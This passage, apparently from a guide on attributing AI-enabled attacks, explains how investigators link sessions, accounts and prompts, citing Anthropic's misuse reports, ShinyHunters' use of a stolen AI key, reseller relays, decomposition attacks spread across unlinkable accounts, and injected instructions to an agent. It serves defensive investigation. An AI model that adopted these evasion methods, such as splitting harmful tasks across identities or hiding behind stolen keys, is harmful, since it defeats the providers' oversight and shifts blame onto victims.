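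Dependence between sessions is much better evidence of coordination than similar wording. If an attacker steals a password in one session and someone uses it against the same victim in another session an hour later, a shared public template can't explain the connection. The investigator still has to rule out that the attacker sold or published the password in between.

The request rate and the hacking tools are weaker evidence of who was responsible. Claude received thousands of requests, at peak several per second, which shows that a program was sending them, but unrelated customers also run programs. The tools were mostly open-source and therefore available to other attackers. Anthropic has not published how it matched the accounts to one another, its evidence for the link to the Chinese state, or any indicators of compromise, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

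Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives two examples of how accounts and tools can mislead investigators. In the first, several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for data theft and extortion, seemed to have their own tools and working methods, but Anthropic judged from their approach and objectives that they belonged to one operation. In the second, a single account was a reseller's relay, through which more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. An investigator who treated that account as one person's would have mistaken the customers' separate requests for parts of a single plan.

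Anthropic also warns that investigators can no longer infer much about who is behind an attack from the skill it required, because AI lets one person run operations that used to need a team. Stolen keys also make attackers harder to identify. One ShinyHunters attacker used a victim's AI key for about three weeks, and during that time the account's records pointed to the victim.

Sometimes the provider's records contain no usable link between accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that cooperating users and independent ones can produce the same visible traffic. In such cases, an investigator needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a seized computer or messages between the account holders.

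### A scale of conclusions

Investigators can avoid overstating a link by naming the narrowest conclusion that their evidence supports.

| Conclusion | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar text | A match in wording or meaning | The "hi" requests from 235 addresses |
| Same technique | The texts work on the model in the same way, even if the words differ | The weapons text in UAC-0099's script and in the Python packages |
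| Same template or tool | A distinctive detail that the template or tool produces and that people rarely produce by chance | The network fingerprint in GreyNoise's 62-address campaign |
| Same campaign | A common aim, and signs of cooperation such as one session using another's private results | The espionage sessions that Anthropic linked |
| Same operator | Control of something private, such as a server or login, after ruling out theft, sharing and resale; or an admission that fits the technical evidence | Alibaba Cloud's instructions to a customer's agent |

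The Alibaba Cloud case supports the strongest conclusion because the developer's tests and the company's admission agree. According to The Hacker News, the company posted the admission on a verified account. An anonymous claim of responsibility would have been much weaker evidence, since people sometimes take credit for attacks they did not carry out.

A case does not have to satisfy every row in turn. The ShinyHunters affiliates used different tools, but Anthropic still had grounds to treat their activity as one operation. Similar texts, however many there are, may never support a stronger conclusion than "same template". A signature that matches a thousand prompts shows that they share certain features, and a template that recurs across hundreds of web pages may have hundreds of users.

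If two of the companies in the invoice case share only the misspelled sentence, they can report a probable common template. If both payments also went to the same bank account, they have good grounds to investigate a single campaign. To conclude that one operator was responsible, they would need to show who controlled that account and the mailboxes that sent the invoices.
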